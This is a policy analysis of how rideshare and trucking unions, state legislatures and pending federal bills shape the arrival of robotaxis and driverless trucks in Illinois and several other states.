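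Uber supported the rideshare union bill, but Council 31 of AFSCME, a union of mostly public employees, opposed it. The Chicago Sun-Times' *Uber, Lyft drivers embrace passage of Illinois measure that lets them unionize* (2026) reports that Council 31 was concerned the arrangement would keep drivers from ever qualifying for benefits full-time employees receive.

Section 13 of the law partly supports that concern. If a company complies with the law in good faith, the state treats it as having met its duties to these drivers under about thirty employment laws, including those on the minimum wage, workers' compensation and unemployment insurance. This protection began before drivers had a union or an agreement. But "ever" is an overstatement, because the protection ends after five years if the state has approved no agreement by then, and the law does not cover drivers whom a court finds to be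 employees under certain federal definitions.

Uber's reasons probably include section 13 and a clause that stops Chicago from making its own rules on drivers' labor relations. Once the state approves an agreement, the city also loses the power to regulate drivers' pay and other subjects the law requires the agreement to cover.

### Whether drivers can bargain over automation

HB 5090 does not mention automation or driverless vehicles. It requires the two sides to bargain over pay, benefits and "other terms and conditions of work", and a union could argue that this phrase covers adding robotaxis to the Uber app. But section 12(b) leaves each company in exclusive control of its product, software, algorithm, operations and service areas. Section 12(d) forbids any agreement that would take away that control, even one an arbitrator writes. A union therefore could not use an agreement to force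 Uber to limit driverless cars or give human drivers the better trips.

That second demand could affect drivers' income. When one app offers both driverless and human-driven cars, its software decides which kind gets each request. Castro, Gao and Martin suggest in a working paper described by the UCLA Anderson Review that a badly managed transition can leave drivers with less income and passengers with worse service.

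An agreement that drivers negotiate must address "compensation or supplemental insurance for job loss" unless both sides waive the subject. This could become a severance payment for drivers displaced by robotaxis, and it would matter more because section 13 limits claims to ordinary unemployment insurance. The law does not define job loss, so a driver whose account still works but who gets half as many trips might not qualify.

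Driverless trips on Waymo's own app fall outside the rideshare union law. The law defines a driver as "an individual who operates a motor vehicle" and a rideshare company as one that connects passengers with such drivers. Waymo would therefore owe no fee and have no duty to bargain. The Pilot Project Act counts software as a licensed driver, but only under traffic and vehicle laws, and it does not make software an individual.

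It is less clear whether the fee would apply to driverless trips if Uber offered Waymo's cars on its app in Illinois, as it does in Atlanta. Uber would still be a rideshare company because of its human drivers, and the fee applies to "each trip originating within this State", which, read literally, includes driverless trips. Uber could argue that the rest of the law concerns only rides with human drivers. The fee is 20 cents a ride, so the dispute would matter more to the union's budget than to the pace of automation.

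If the union wins higher pay, human-driven rides will cost Uber and Lyft more, but Waymo's costs will not change. Drivers could gain in the short term and face stronger competition from robotaxis later. HB 5090 therefore cannot substitute for a policy on robotaxis, though this is not a good reason to deny drivers a union.

Buckner supported rideshare unionization while sponsoring the pilot, saying that the state should not leave workers out. He defended the pilot by telling WBBM Newsradio that he did not want Illinois to "not have any idea what the future looks like". He has also promoted the technology as a way to make streets safer, improve access to transportation and grow the economy.

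The two positions are compatible, but the laws work poorly together. HB 5090 lets drivers bargain collectively with Uber and Lyft, while the Pilot Project Act would let a competitor operate with no duty to bargain with them.

### Blocking, slowing or compensating

People who want to block robotaxis argue that drivers would bear the losses while much of the profit went to Alphabet. Blocking is also the only option that does not depend on a later promise of help. Its main drawback is safety. If 1,000 robotaxis replaced ordinary human driving at the mileage and injury rates Waymo reports elsewhere, there would be about 165 fewer injury crashes a year. The reduction might be smaller in Chicago because of its winters and because rideshare drivers may be safer than average. Still, anyone who wants a permanent ban should explain why protecting these jobs is worth the additional injuries.

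Many drivers quit within their first year, according to the UCLA Anderson Review, so a driverless fleet that grew no faster than drivers left might force few of them out. SEIU has proposed such a limit, which would admit one driverless car for each departing driver. The Atlanta union wants a narrower limit, a ban on robotaxi pickups at the city's airport, where drivers have long found reliable work.

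Uber and Lyft can keep signing up new drivers. If a new driver replaced each one who left, the number of human drivers would stay the same while the robotaxi fleet grew, and drivers' earnings could fall. A limit on driverless cars would reliably protect drivers' incomes only if the state also limited new drivers, which would shut out people who need the work.

Compensation plans would allow the technology but make its owners pay part of the cost. The Atlanta union has proposed a fee of $0.50 to $1 on each robotaxi ride to fund job training and other help. USC Marshall describes a larger plan from Georgios Petropoulos, an economist at the University of Southern California. Displaced drivers who retrained would receive half of their lost wages for up to two years while they moved into related work. Drivers would also have personal training accounts, funded partly by a small per-mile fee on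 driverless trips.

The Atlanta fee would not pay for wage insurance on that scale. If 1,000 robotaxis each gave 20 rides a day, a $1 fee per ride would raise $7.3 million a year. Replacing half the pay of 1,500 full-time drivers at $23 an hour could cost up to $36 million a year, though it would cost less if the drivers found other jobs quickly, since the insurance covers only lost wages. The fee alone would probably pay for training and modest grants.

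Deciding who qualifies would also be hard. When a factory closes, officials can use its payroll to identify the workers who lost jobs, but rideshare drivers choose their hours, use more than one app and may lose work gradually for several reasons. HB 5090 could help because it now requires companies to report how many rides each driver gives. The state could compare a driver's record before and after robotaxis arrived. But the law keeps those records confidential and restricts their use, so legislators would have to authorize the comparison, preferably before a pilot began.

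## How similar bills fared in other states

The Illinois Teamsters point to other states as evidence that legislators can reject driverless vehicles. In April the Teamsters listed Minnesota, New York, Virginia, Washington State and Washington, D.C., as places that had "cancelled or postponed plans" to expand legalization. Pluribus News credited the union with helping to defeat bills in six states, three of which are also on the union's list. Among the proposals whose outcomes can be traced, none lost a vote of a full chamber; they lapsed in committee or a governor withdrew them.

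| Place | Who listed it | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Both | Bills stalled in committee and lapsed with the session |
| Washington State | Both | Senate bill lapsed in committee |
| Virginia | Both | Neither list identifies a bill or a vote |
| New York | Teamsters | Governor withdrew her proposal |
| Washington, D.C. | Teamsters | The list identifies no measure or vote |
| Oregon | Pluribus News | Bill apparently lapsed in committee |
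| Maryland | Pluribus News | Bill failed, by Pluribus News's account |
| Missouri | Pluribus News | The list identifies no bill or vote |

### Bills that ran out of time

Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 6243* (2026) would have set rules for vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. LegiList's *SB 6243* (2026) shows only one step after the bill's introduction, a referral to the Senate transportation committee on 20 January. BillTrack50 (2026) lists the bill as dead on 12 March. On 2 March, the House transportation committee held a work session on driverless cars, with material from Waymo, Zoox and officials in California and Arizona, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Committee Documents* (2026). Legislators were still gathering information and had postponed a decision, as the Teamsters wrote, but they had not rejected the technology.

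Oregon's bill was apparently HB 4085, which had sponsors from both parties. PolicyRisk's *OR HB4085 2026R1* (2026) shows a hearing on 9 February and the bill still in committee when the legislature adjourned on 6 March. In even-numbered years Oregon's legislature meets for about 35 days and Washington's for about 60, so a complicated new bill can easily run out of time even if no one organizes against it. The Teamsters may well have lobbied against both states' bills, but the records can't show how much difference that made.

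Senator Sara Love was the lead sponsor of Maryland's bill, and a Waymo policy manager spoke in favor of it, according to The Banner. Pluribus News counts the bill among those defeated.

Minnesota offers better evidence of labor's influence. As in Illinois, the law did not clearly address driverless cars. Waymo told the Minnesota Star Tribune, in a story that Mass Transit carried, that it wanted rules "rather than potentially operating in an uncertain regulatory environment". It backed HF 3513, a House bill from Republican Representative Jon Koznick. Some Democrats, business groups and disability advocates also supported the company's plan.

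In Minnesota, a local SEIU chapter that was organizing rideshare drivers had opposed legalizing driverless cars even before Waymo announced its plans for the Twin Cities. The Teamsters and the AFL-CIO then asked for a study of safety and automation's effect on workers before the state authorized the cars, according to Axios' *Debate over driverless cars heats up at Minnesota's Capitol* (2026). Both groups have influence with the state's Democrats, who controlled the Senate.

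In Minnesota, HF 3513 stalled in the House transportation committee, as the Minnesota House's *Minnesota's move to autonomous vehicles stalls in transportation committee* reported. A bill with an advisory board and a state permit process also failed to get through that committee, according to KAXE's *Self-driving car regulations stall in Minnesota House committee* (2026). A Senate bill got further. The Minnesota Legislature's official record, *SF 4618* (2026), shows that the Senate transportation committee approved an amended version on 7 April and sent it to the judiciary committee, where it stayed. The Senate passed its main transportation bill without driverless cars, which FOX 9's *Senate transportation bill without Waymo highlights dysfunction in House* attributed partly to gridlock in the House. The unions got the delay they wanted, but may not have got the study they also wanted.

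### New York and Massachusetts

In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, included a robotaxi plan in her budget proposal. State law requires drivers to keep one hand on the wheel, which effectively rules out driverless service. The plan would have let companies apply to run driverless commercial pilots outside New York City. Particle.news' *Hochul Withdraws Robotaxi Plan Outside NYC, Stalling Waymo's Push Into New York* lists the terms as state approval, a $1 million application fee, $5 million in financial security and a ban on service in cities of more than a million people. The Illinois bill uses the same population figure to allow service, and Cook County qualifies because it has at least a million residents.

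Hochul withdrew the plan on 19 February, before legislators had voted on it. Reuters's *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (2026) reported her spokesperson's explanation that talks with legislators and others had shown too little support. Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says 'Way-No' to Driverless Cabs* (2026) attributed the reversal to lawmakers and labor. It added that the timing puzzled some observers because neither chamber had yet published its response to the budget.

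A drivers' group with links to Uber welcomed the decision. The group represents people whose work is at risk, but Uber competes with Waymo in some cities, so the opposition was only partly a labor movement.

Waymo separately received its first permit to test in New York City in August 2025, for up to eight cars in Manhattan and Downtown Brooklyn with a trained specialist at the wheel. The permit expired on 31 March 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani showed "no eagerness to revive it", according to Zipper's opinion article *Cities Like NYC Shouldn't Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (2026). The city could end the testing by letting the permit expire, without banning anything or finding fault with the cars. Chicago has no comparable power, because Illinois law already stops cities from prohibiting vehicles with automated driving systems.

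A second governor's office, in Massachusetts, backed away more quietly. Governor Maura Healey's staff had considered adding language legalizing driverless ride services to an economic development bill, the Mass Wins Act. They dropped it in the spring of 2026 after the state's economic development secretary, Eric Paley, met labor leaders, including some from the App Drivers Union. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) described this in December, drawing on a Boston Globe report. The headline overstates the drama, but a change of text after an identifiable meeting is stronger evidence of union influence than a bill dying in a crowded committee.

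The App Drivers Union represents more than 70,000 drivers in Massachusetts. Illinois drivers may gain similar political influence once they have a certified union, although the union could not use its ride fees for lobbying.

### California's truck rules and the Teamsters' lawsuit

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which driverless vehicles to allow on public roads. A 2012 law allowed testing, and since 2018 the DMV has issued permits for cars with nobody at the wheel. Its rules excluded vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds. In 2023 and 2024 the legislature passed bills to require human operators in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. On 28 April 2026 the DMV lifted the weight limit by regulation.

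California's new rules are much stricter than the Illinois bill. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a sequence of testing with a safety driver, testing without one and then commercial service. Developers must complete 500,000 miles at each testing stage for heavy trucks and 50,000 for cars. Companies must also report total mileage, system failures and cases in which someone has to move a stuck vehicle. If safety requires it, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, speed, location or operation in bad weather, none of which Illinois officials could do under the Pilot Project Act.

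The mileage requirement is easier to meet for a company that already runs trucks in Texas, because only 100,000 of the 500,000 miles at each stage have to be driven in California, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Ten trucks averaging 500 miles a day would cover the California portion in 20 days. The rules still exclude household movers' trucks, oversized loads, bulk liquids and hazardous materials. Driverless heavy trucks also have to stay off most local streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less, unless the street is on a direct route between freight facilities.

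Teamsters California filed a lawsuit on 5 August in Alameda County Superior Court against defendants including the DMV and the state's finance department. The main legal ground is procedural. The California Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to prepare a detailed economic study, called a standardized regulatory impact assessment, for a "major" regulation. The threshold is $50 million in costs or benefits in the first year. The DMV estimated that its rules would cost $5.8 million and did not prepare the study.

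In its complaint, the union estimates direct costs of almost $288 million in the first year, or almost $576 million with indirect costs, according to Riquelmy's *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*. Even a fifth of the direct estimate would pass the threshold. But the union counted what truck companies would invest in buildings, vehicles, test drivers and technicians, while the DMV seems to have counted mainly what the rules would cost people and businesses. The case may therefore depend on whether investment that a rule allows but doesn't require counts as an effect of the rule.

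This puts the Teamsters in the odd position of arguing that driverless trucks would bring California a lot of investment. Their better-known claim, that the trucks could "eventually wipe out" more than 200,000 driving jobs, helps the legal argument less because the threshold concerns the first year. But the claim does cast doubt on the DMV's assertion, as the complaint describes it, that the rules would not eliminate any jobs. That assertion may be true of the first year of testing with safety drivers, but it is hard to believe in the long run because the technology is meant to run trucks without them.

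The union wants a judge to set the amended rules aside, stop the DMV from enforcing them and declare them major regulations. A complete victory could also remove the DMV's power to limit fleets and the new requirement to report stuck vehicles, which address the kind of failures the Teamsters have criticized Waymo for. A 2024 statute would keep some duties in place, including police notices to companies whose cars break traffic laws. The judge could instead strike down only the truck provisions.

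The suit did not halt the program, and within days Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test heavy trucks, according to Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*. The DMV had filed no response when NBC Palm Springs (2026) covered the suit on the day it was filed, and no ruling has been reported since. If the union wins on procedure alone, the DMV could carry out the study and adopt similar rules again. A political reversal might last longer. In August the Teamsters (2026) announced that Xavier Becerra, a candidate to succeed Governor Newsom in January 2027, had committed to undoing the truck rules if elected.

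### New Jersey's three-year pilot

A bill in New Jersey has advanced without visible union opposition. The state's Senate transportation committee approved it unanimously on 11 May 2026 (Blackburn, 2026, *Senate panel approves bill that would create autonomous vehicle pilot program*). All nine witnesses supported it, including a Waymo representative. *Driverless cars get green light from NJ Senate panel* (New Jersey Monitor, 2026) mentions no union among them. This doesn't show that unions accept the bill, but it differs markedly from Illinois, where the Teamsters have campaigned against a similar one.

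An earlier version of the New Jersey bill stalled over industry and safety concerns, including concerns about its five-year testing period. Senator Andrew Zwicker, the sponsor, shortened the period to three years and excluded large trucks. New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026) excludes only vehicles whose drivers need a commercial license, which for ordinary freight generally means those over 26,000 pounds. That is less restrictive than New Jersey Monitor's report that the bill bars anything "larger than a personal car". Many package delivery vans weigh less than 26,000 pounds and could take part, so the exclusion would protect Teamsters who drive tractor-trailers but not necessarily those who drive UPS vans.

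Much of the bill closely follows the Illinois one. Both require the transportation department to approve an application that is "complete and accurate", companies to report material changes within 30 days, and the first responder plan to have the same contents. The two probably share a model text. The overlap gives some support to the Illinois trial lawyers' suspicion that the language came from outside the legislature, but it doesn't show that a company wrote it.

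Zwicker's bill adds safeguards to that common text:

- Each company must drive 50,000 miles on New Jersey roads with a person at the wheel, without causing a major incident, before removing the driver.
- The transportation commissioner can stop a company immediately if its vehicles put the public at risk.
- The company is liable for traffic violations when there is no human driver.
- The state publishes crash data and, after the pilot, an evaluation with recommendations.

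The cars would also have to avoid school zones, construction zones and areas with many pedestrian collisions. A business group complained that this could keep them out of the cities where people most want the service. Local governments could not ban the cars or impose their own fees on them. A nine-member task force would oversee the pilot, with seats for a developer, an insurer and a car dealers' representative but none for labor.

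Tesla is the New Jersey bill's most prominent opponent. The bill requires a camera system and two other kinds of sensor, while Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone. In *Contact Members of the New Jersey Legislature to Oppose S. 1677 / A. 3968*, Tesla tells supporters that the bill "specifically bans Tesla". The text doesn't name Tesla, and the company could comply by adding hardware, but the effect on its current cars would be the same as a ban.

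New Jersey has not yet passed its bill. The Assembly version moved to the appropriations committee on 1 June, according to FastDemocracy's *A 3968* (2026), and the Senate version was in the budget committee in late June. Neither had reached a floor vote by then. The bill was still pending on 9 July, when *New Jersey's robotaxi bill could ban Tesla over lidar* (Popa, 2026) reported that New York legislators were considering a nearly identical one. New Jersey's session runs until January 2028, so Zwicker has a year longer to pass the bill than the Illinois sponsors have to pass theirs.

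### How Illinois compares

| | Legal starting position | Who decides | Trucks | What labor was offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois (Pilot Project Act) | Licensing law implies a human driver | Legislature, then the transportation department | Included | Nothing in the text |
| New York (Hochul's plan) | One hand on the wheel | Governor and legislature, with a city permit for tests in New York City | Plan concerned robotaxis | No reported terms |
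| California (2026 rules) | Driverless cars legal since 2018, heavy trucks barred | DMV, plus the utilities commission for robotaxi service | Included, with exceptions | Public comment |
| New Jersey (S1677) | Driverless cars not allowed | Legislature, then the transportation department | Excluded if the driver needs a commercial license | Exclusion of the heaviest trucks |

Unions have done best where autonomous vehicles needed a legislature's approval, because opponents can stop a bill by blocking it at any one of many stages. In California, by contrast, regulators lifted the truck ban without a legislative vote. This helps explain why the Illinois Teamsters would fight even a small pilot. If the sponsors corrected the dates in the Pilot Project Act, the transportation department could later allow autonomous vehicles statewide by rule. The unions would then have to persuade legislators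 to block the expansion, instead of just persuading them to leave the law unchanged.

Removing trucks from the bill could win over the Teamsters, but it would not satisfy every union. Hochul's plan covered robotaxis and excluded New York City, and labor still resisted it. In Massachusetts, the rideshare drivers' union was central to the opposition. New Jersey's cutoff, the commercial license threshold, would not fully meet the Illinois Teamsters' request for a ban on driverless deliveries, since many delivery vans fall below it.

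The proposals in these places offered labor very little. None of the four in the table is known to include retraining, wage insurance or a limit tied to the number of drivers who leave. The Development Act, Illinois's stricter rival bill, would give unions two seats, which is more than Zwicker's task force would give them.

### Criticism of the union's strategy

The trucking industry argues, against the Teamsters, that driverless trucks would save lives and ease a driver shortage, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (2026). If companies cannot fill driving jobs, the first driverless trucks might displace few people. But a shortage at present wages could also be a reason to pay drivers more, and it would not protect drivers' jobs once driverless trucks became cheap and common.

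The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, thinks the Teamsters should adapt to driverless vehicles as they once adapted to motor vehicles. Its *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026) recalls that the union began with drivers of horse-drawn wagons. When motor vehicles arrived, the union recruited their drivers, retrained its members and helped write the new rules. But motor trucks still needed drivers, who could join the union, while driverless trucks are meant to operate without them. The union could organize mechanics and remote staff, but there would probably be fewer of them than drivers.

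R Street concedes that the union's procedural complaint "may have merit" but objects that the lawsuit seeks repeal instead of the missing study. That is only partly right, because if a court declared the rules major, the DMV would have to do the study before adopting them again. R Street also argues that talk of safety conceals a concern about jobs. The Teamsters state that concern openly in their announcement of the suit, which calls driverless trucks "an existential threat" to members' livelihoods.

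The Teamsters answer the charge of obstruction by saying they are "pro-worker and pro-safety, not anti-technology", as Fred Zuckerman, the union's general secretary-treasurer, put it in Fuels Market News' *Teamsters celebrate defeat of HB 135* after a Kentucky Senate committee rejected a bill to legalize autonomous vehicles in 2023. The union's own bills partly support this. In Massachusetts it wants a human operator in every autonomous vehicle, according to the Revere Journal's *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars* (2025), and in New York it backed requiring a licensed driver in autonomous vehicles of 10,000 pounds or more. Such rules would allow the software but remove most of the financial reason to use it. Shane Gusman, the union's legislative director in California, was blunter, telling TechCrunch that the union opposed both "the deployment and testing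 of this technology", as quoted by Hoodline (2025).

Kentucky also shows the risk of relying only on blocking bills. In 2024, a year after the victory that Zuckerman celebrated, the legislature legalized driverless vehicles over the governor's veto. The Illinois Teamsters have offered to support a bill or stay neutral in return for protections, and that offer gives them the most leverage while Buckner still needs votes.

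## Federal bills that could override Illinois law

Congress could undo much of what the unions win in Springfield. Two bills in the US House of Representatives would set national rules for driverless vehicles and limit what states may add to them. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 covers automated vehicles of every kind, including Waymo's cars. The BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transportation funding bill, includes provisions on driverless trucks and buses. The full House has not voted on either bill.

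### When the driver is part of the car

The federal government regulates vehicles, while the states regulate drivers and traffic. NHTSA sets safety standards for equipment such as brakes, airbags and mirrors, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply. Illinois licenses drivers, registers vehicles, requires insurance and writes the traffic code. If NHTSA has a standard for some aspect of a vehicle's performance, existing law allows a state standard on that aspect only if it is identical. NHTSA has no such standard for automated driving systems, so for now Illinois law has little to conflict with.

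A driverless car does not fit this division well because its software is equipment that does the driver's job. After Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin, they drew both local traffic citations and a federal recall, each an ordinary use of government power. A state could likewise describe the driving test in Illinois's Development Act as licensing, while a manufacturer could describe it as a performance standard.

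Federal truck rules also depend on someone being in the cab. The driver of a stopped truck must set out warning triangles, which a truck with no one aboard cannot do. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA) noted in a letter to the House that regulators granted a temporary waiver in October 2025 allowing automated trucks to use cab-mounted beacons instead.

Waymo's cars have a steering wheel and pedals, which makes the federal design standards easy to meet. Zoox's robotaxi has neither, and the company obtained a federal exemption in the summer of 2026. Bode wrote on the technology site Techdirt in September that NHTSA is investigating Tesla's Cybercab under the same standards. Waymo's main legal obstacle in Chicago is state law.

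Federal regulators could override parts of Illinois law without an act of Congress. The Trump administration is developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). If NHTSA issued these requirements as formal safety standards, Illinois could not keep a different standard on the same subject, and a company could use the federal standards to challenge the state driving test.

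### The SELF DRIVE Act

Representative Bob Latta introduced H.R. 7390, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 5 February 2026. The bill would bar a manufacturer from selling an automated vehicle, or putting one into interstate commerce, without first developing a "safety case", a file of claims, arguments and evidence that the driving system is safe. The manufacturer would describe the hardware, software and operational design domain, analyze the hazards, and explain how the system meets a list of competencies, including responding to school buses and emergency vehicles, obeying state and local traffic law, and coming to a safe stop when necessary.

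The company would write the safety case itself and give it to NHTSA on request. No official would have to approve it before the cars went into service. The safety case is still far more than the short certification in the Pilot Project Act. NHTSA could seek civil penalties from a company that did not comply.

The bill would also create a national crash database. Manufacturers would report crashes that involved a death, a trip to the hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow truck or a struck pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. They would also report their mileage every quarter for at least five years. The Pilot Project Act does not require mileage reports.

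Bilirakis (2026), in *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390*, offered a revised text dated three days after Latta's. Its pre-emption clause forbids two kinds of state or local law:

- A law that "prohibits in whole or in part a manufacturer from" making, selling, importing or "introducing or delivering for introduction into interstate commerce" an automated vehicle, "if the manufacturer develops a safety case".
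- A law that requires manufacturers "to report information about a covered crash" to a state or local government.

States could still enforce requirements identical to the federal ones, and injured people could still sue under common law. States and cities would also keep their traffic laws, vehicle registration, inspections, congestion management, insurance rules, general consumer protection and environmental laws. Bilirakis added an exception, absent from Latta's version, for authority over how vehicles operate, as long as it is "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the driving system. The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a record of the bill's progress, mentions no amendment at the subcommittee vote, so it is unclear which text the members approved.

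*Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, from the law firm Sidley, describes the clause as preventing states and cities from restricting these vehicles once the manufacturer has met its obligations. The wording is narrower, covering making, selling and introducing vehicles into commerce but not mentioning operating them, and Waymo operates its robotaxis instead of selling them. A company would argue that putting a robotaxi on the street in Chicago introduces it into interstate commerce, and that a ban on driverless service therefore prohibits that introduction "in part". Illinois would answer that Congress could easily have written "operate".

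Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected in January to an earlier draft because it would eliminate "accountability to state and local governments". The later exceptions address only part of this objection, since a state that found a safety case unconvincing would still have no clear power to keep the vehicle out.

### The BUILD America 250 Act

The other bill, H.R. 8870, would create the first federal framework for automated commercial vehicles in interstate commerce. Federal law generally defines a commercial vehicle as one that is rated above 10,000 pounds, is built to carry more than eight passengers for pay, or carries hazardous materials that require warning placards. Waymo's cars do not meet this definition. The bill may cover a delivery truck that never leaves Cook County, because the last leg of a shipment from another state can count as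 interstate commerce.

The US Department of Transportation would have two years to write a national safety standard. A manufacturer would need a safety case showing that its vehicle provides an "equivalent or greater level of safety" compared with a human-driven one (quoted in Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*, 2026). This benchmark is clearer than the SELF DRIVE Act's, but nobody yet has enough data on driverless trucks to show that they meet it.

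The fullest summary comes from Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*. (Their headline is wrong, as their own text makes clear: only a House committee has passed the bill.) The department would have to put into regulation the incident reports that companies now file under a NHTSA order. A human would have to be on board in three cases:

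- The vehicle carries placarded hazardous materials.
- The vehicle carries mainly children, as a school bus does.
- The driving system is only Level 3, in which case a person must sit in the driver's seat, ready to take over.

An ordinary Level 4 freight truck or a city bus could therefore run with nobody aboard. The department could require remote staff for transit buses and motorcoaches to have more training or a special license endorsement.

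García (2026), a House member from Illinois, proposed an amendment that would have temporarily required a licensed operator on driverless transit buses and motorcoaches. The committee does not seem to have adopted this requirement, because Peters and colleagues' summary of the bill after the committee vote does not include it.

The bill is stricter about remote staff. Anyone who drives a truck remotely, or stands ready to take over, would need to be qualified and licensed to drive commercial vehicles, and time spent monitoring would count toward the legal limit on driving hours. These workers and the dispatchers of driverless trucks would have to be in the United States. The rule would not cover robotaxis, so Waymo could keep using its agents in the Philippines.

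### Where the bills stand

A House subcommittee voted 12 to 11 on 10 February to forward the SELF DRIVE Act to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) called the bill bipartisan, but Peters and colleagues wrote in June that the committee had not reached a bipartisan consensus on it. By then the committee had passed a separate vehicle bill without major automation provisions. PolicySoup's bill tracker, *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, lists the SELF DRIVE Act as still in committee. The bill's deadline for the crash database rule, 30 September 2026, has passed, so the sponsors would have to change at least that date.

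The BUILD bill had much broader support. The House transportation committee approved it 62 to 2 on 22 May, but then it slowed down. In June, senators on several committees were still writing their own version, according to Roll Call's *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge* (2026). Ogozalek (2026), in *Graves*, reported in July that the House floor vote would have to wait until after the August recess. The existing transportation law was due to expire on 30 September, and the Senate committee chair, Shelley Moore Capito, wanted to extend it through 11 December (Ogozalek, 2026, *Capito eyes highway extension through Dec. 11 in spending stopgap*).

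The bill had not cleared the House committee by 18 November, according to *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026). There is no sign that either chamber has voted on either bill since. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The truck provisions are more likely to return than the SELF DRIVE Act. Democrats won the House in November, and Representative Rick Larsen, who introduced the BUILD bill with the Republican chair, Sam Graves, is likely to lead the committee. Larsen has said the next round of talks will not start from scratch, despite petitions from advocates who want a new bill. The SELF DRIVE Act passed its subcommittee by one vote while Republicans held the majority. It would now need Democratic support or inclusion in a larger package that both parties want. A Senate committee was reportedly working on a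 bill that would cover both cars and trucks.

### What Illinois would keep

Illinois currently has all the powers below, though it has taken some of them away from its cities. The table is based on Bilirakis's version of the SELF DRIVE Act and the BUILD bill as the House committee approved it.

| Power | Under the SELF DRIVE Act | Under the BUILD bill |
|---|---|---|
| Banning driverless service | In doubt | Kept for robotaxis; for trucks, kept unless the US Department of Transportation objects |
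| Requiring a permit | Probably kept for paperwork, in doubt for a driving test | Same as for a ban |
| Setting insurance | Kept | No reported change |
| Local rules in Chicago | Kept for traffic and congestion | No reported change for robotaxis |
| Requiring a human in trucks | In doubt | Kept unless the department objects |

Illinois would have a weak defense for a ban on robotaxis under the SELF DRIVE Act because its current rule is only inferred from the driver licensing section of state law. The bill's list of protected state powers includes vehicle registration but not driver licensing. Illinois could call its rule a traffic law, or an operating rule under Bilirakis's extra exception. But a rule that keeps a car off the road because software is driving is hard to describe as unrelated to the driving system's performance. A court might still side with Illinois because the bill's preemption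 clause does not mention operation.

The Pilot Project Act's permit would probably survive, since it requires little more than forms and proof of insurance. The Development Act, the stricter bill that ABATE wants, is much more vulnerable and could lose its main safeguards. Its review committee and driving test would judge how well the system drives, which is the subject of the federal safety case, and a refused permit would keep the car out of service.

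Illinois also could not require manufacturers to send it their own reports of crashes in the federal database, though it could get access to the federal information. States could still collect other figures, such as mileage, blocked streets or calls to remote staff. The clause covers only reports made to a government, so the Development Act's public web pages might survive, although a company would surely challenge them.

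The SELF DRIVE Act expressly leaves insurance requirements to the states, so Illinois could require $1 million, $6 million or more in coverage.

The Illinois bill would restrict Chicago's power to regulate autonomous vehicles more than the federal legislation would. The SELF DRIVE Act, the federal bill, protects traffic and congestion rules made by a "political subdivision of a State", which includes a city. But it would not restore any power that Illinois had withdrawn, and the state's Pilot Project Act would end local regulation of autonomous vehicles regardless of what Congress did.

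For trucks, the BUILD bill relies on section 31141 of title 49 of the US Code, which already lets the Department of Transportation review state laws on commercial vehicle safety. The department can block a state law that is stricter than the federal rule if it finds that the law has no safety benefit, conflicts with the federal rule or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. In 2018 it used this power to block California's meal and rest break rules for truck drivers. The Teamsters and others challenged the decision and lost in a federal appeals court in 2021.

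An Illinois law requiring a human in every heavy truck would thus stay in force until the department acted against it. Sidley calls this pre-emption narrow. A separate House bill, the *AMERICA DRIVES Act*, would go further and directly override state laws requiring a human occupant. The office of Congressman Fong, who sponsored that bill, announced that the BUILD bill includes "key provisions" from it. The difference in pre-emption may be small in practice under an administration that wants more automated vehicles on the road, since the department could begin a review soon after its own standard was ready.

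If the Illinois Teamsters won the ban on driverless deliveries they have asked for in a deal in Springfield, and the BUILD bill then became law, federal officials could later cancel the ban for most heavy trucks. The ban would be more likely to survive for light delivery vans, which fall below the federal weight threshold.

### Why unions and truckers disagree

The Transport Workers Union, which represents bus and subway workers, welcomed the BUILD bill. In the union's *Surface Transportation Reauthorization bill is a Massive Victory for Workers*, president John Samuelsen called it "a massive win for workers and the riding public". The union praised the national safety standard, the requirement to have a person on board school buses and vehicles carrying hazardous loads, and planned rules on bus operators' other duties, such as helping disabled passengers board.

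School bus drivers would see a real gain, but "massive" seems too strong a word for what city bus drivers would get. They would have a safety standard and possibly further rules, but no guarantee of a person on the bus. In Peters and colleagues' summary, the department "may" add requirements for transit, whereas the union described it as directed to do so. The union commented before the committee vote, so it may also have expected more changes.

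Teamsters statements on either federal bill are hard to find. Bloomberg Government reported that an industry group representing Waymo had pushed the SELF DRIVE Act "against union resistance", but didn't name the unions. The Teamsters are unlikely to welcome the BUILD bill, because their position in the states is that every heavy truck should have a human on board. The bill would allow most freight trucks to run with no one on board and give the federal government a way to block state laws that require a driver.

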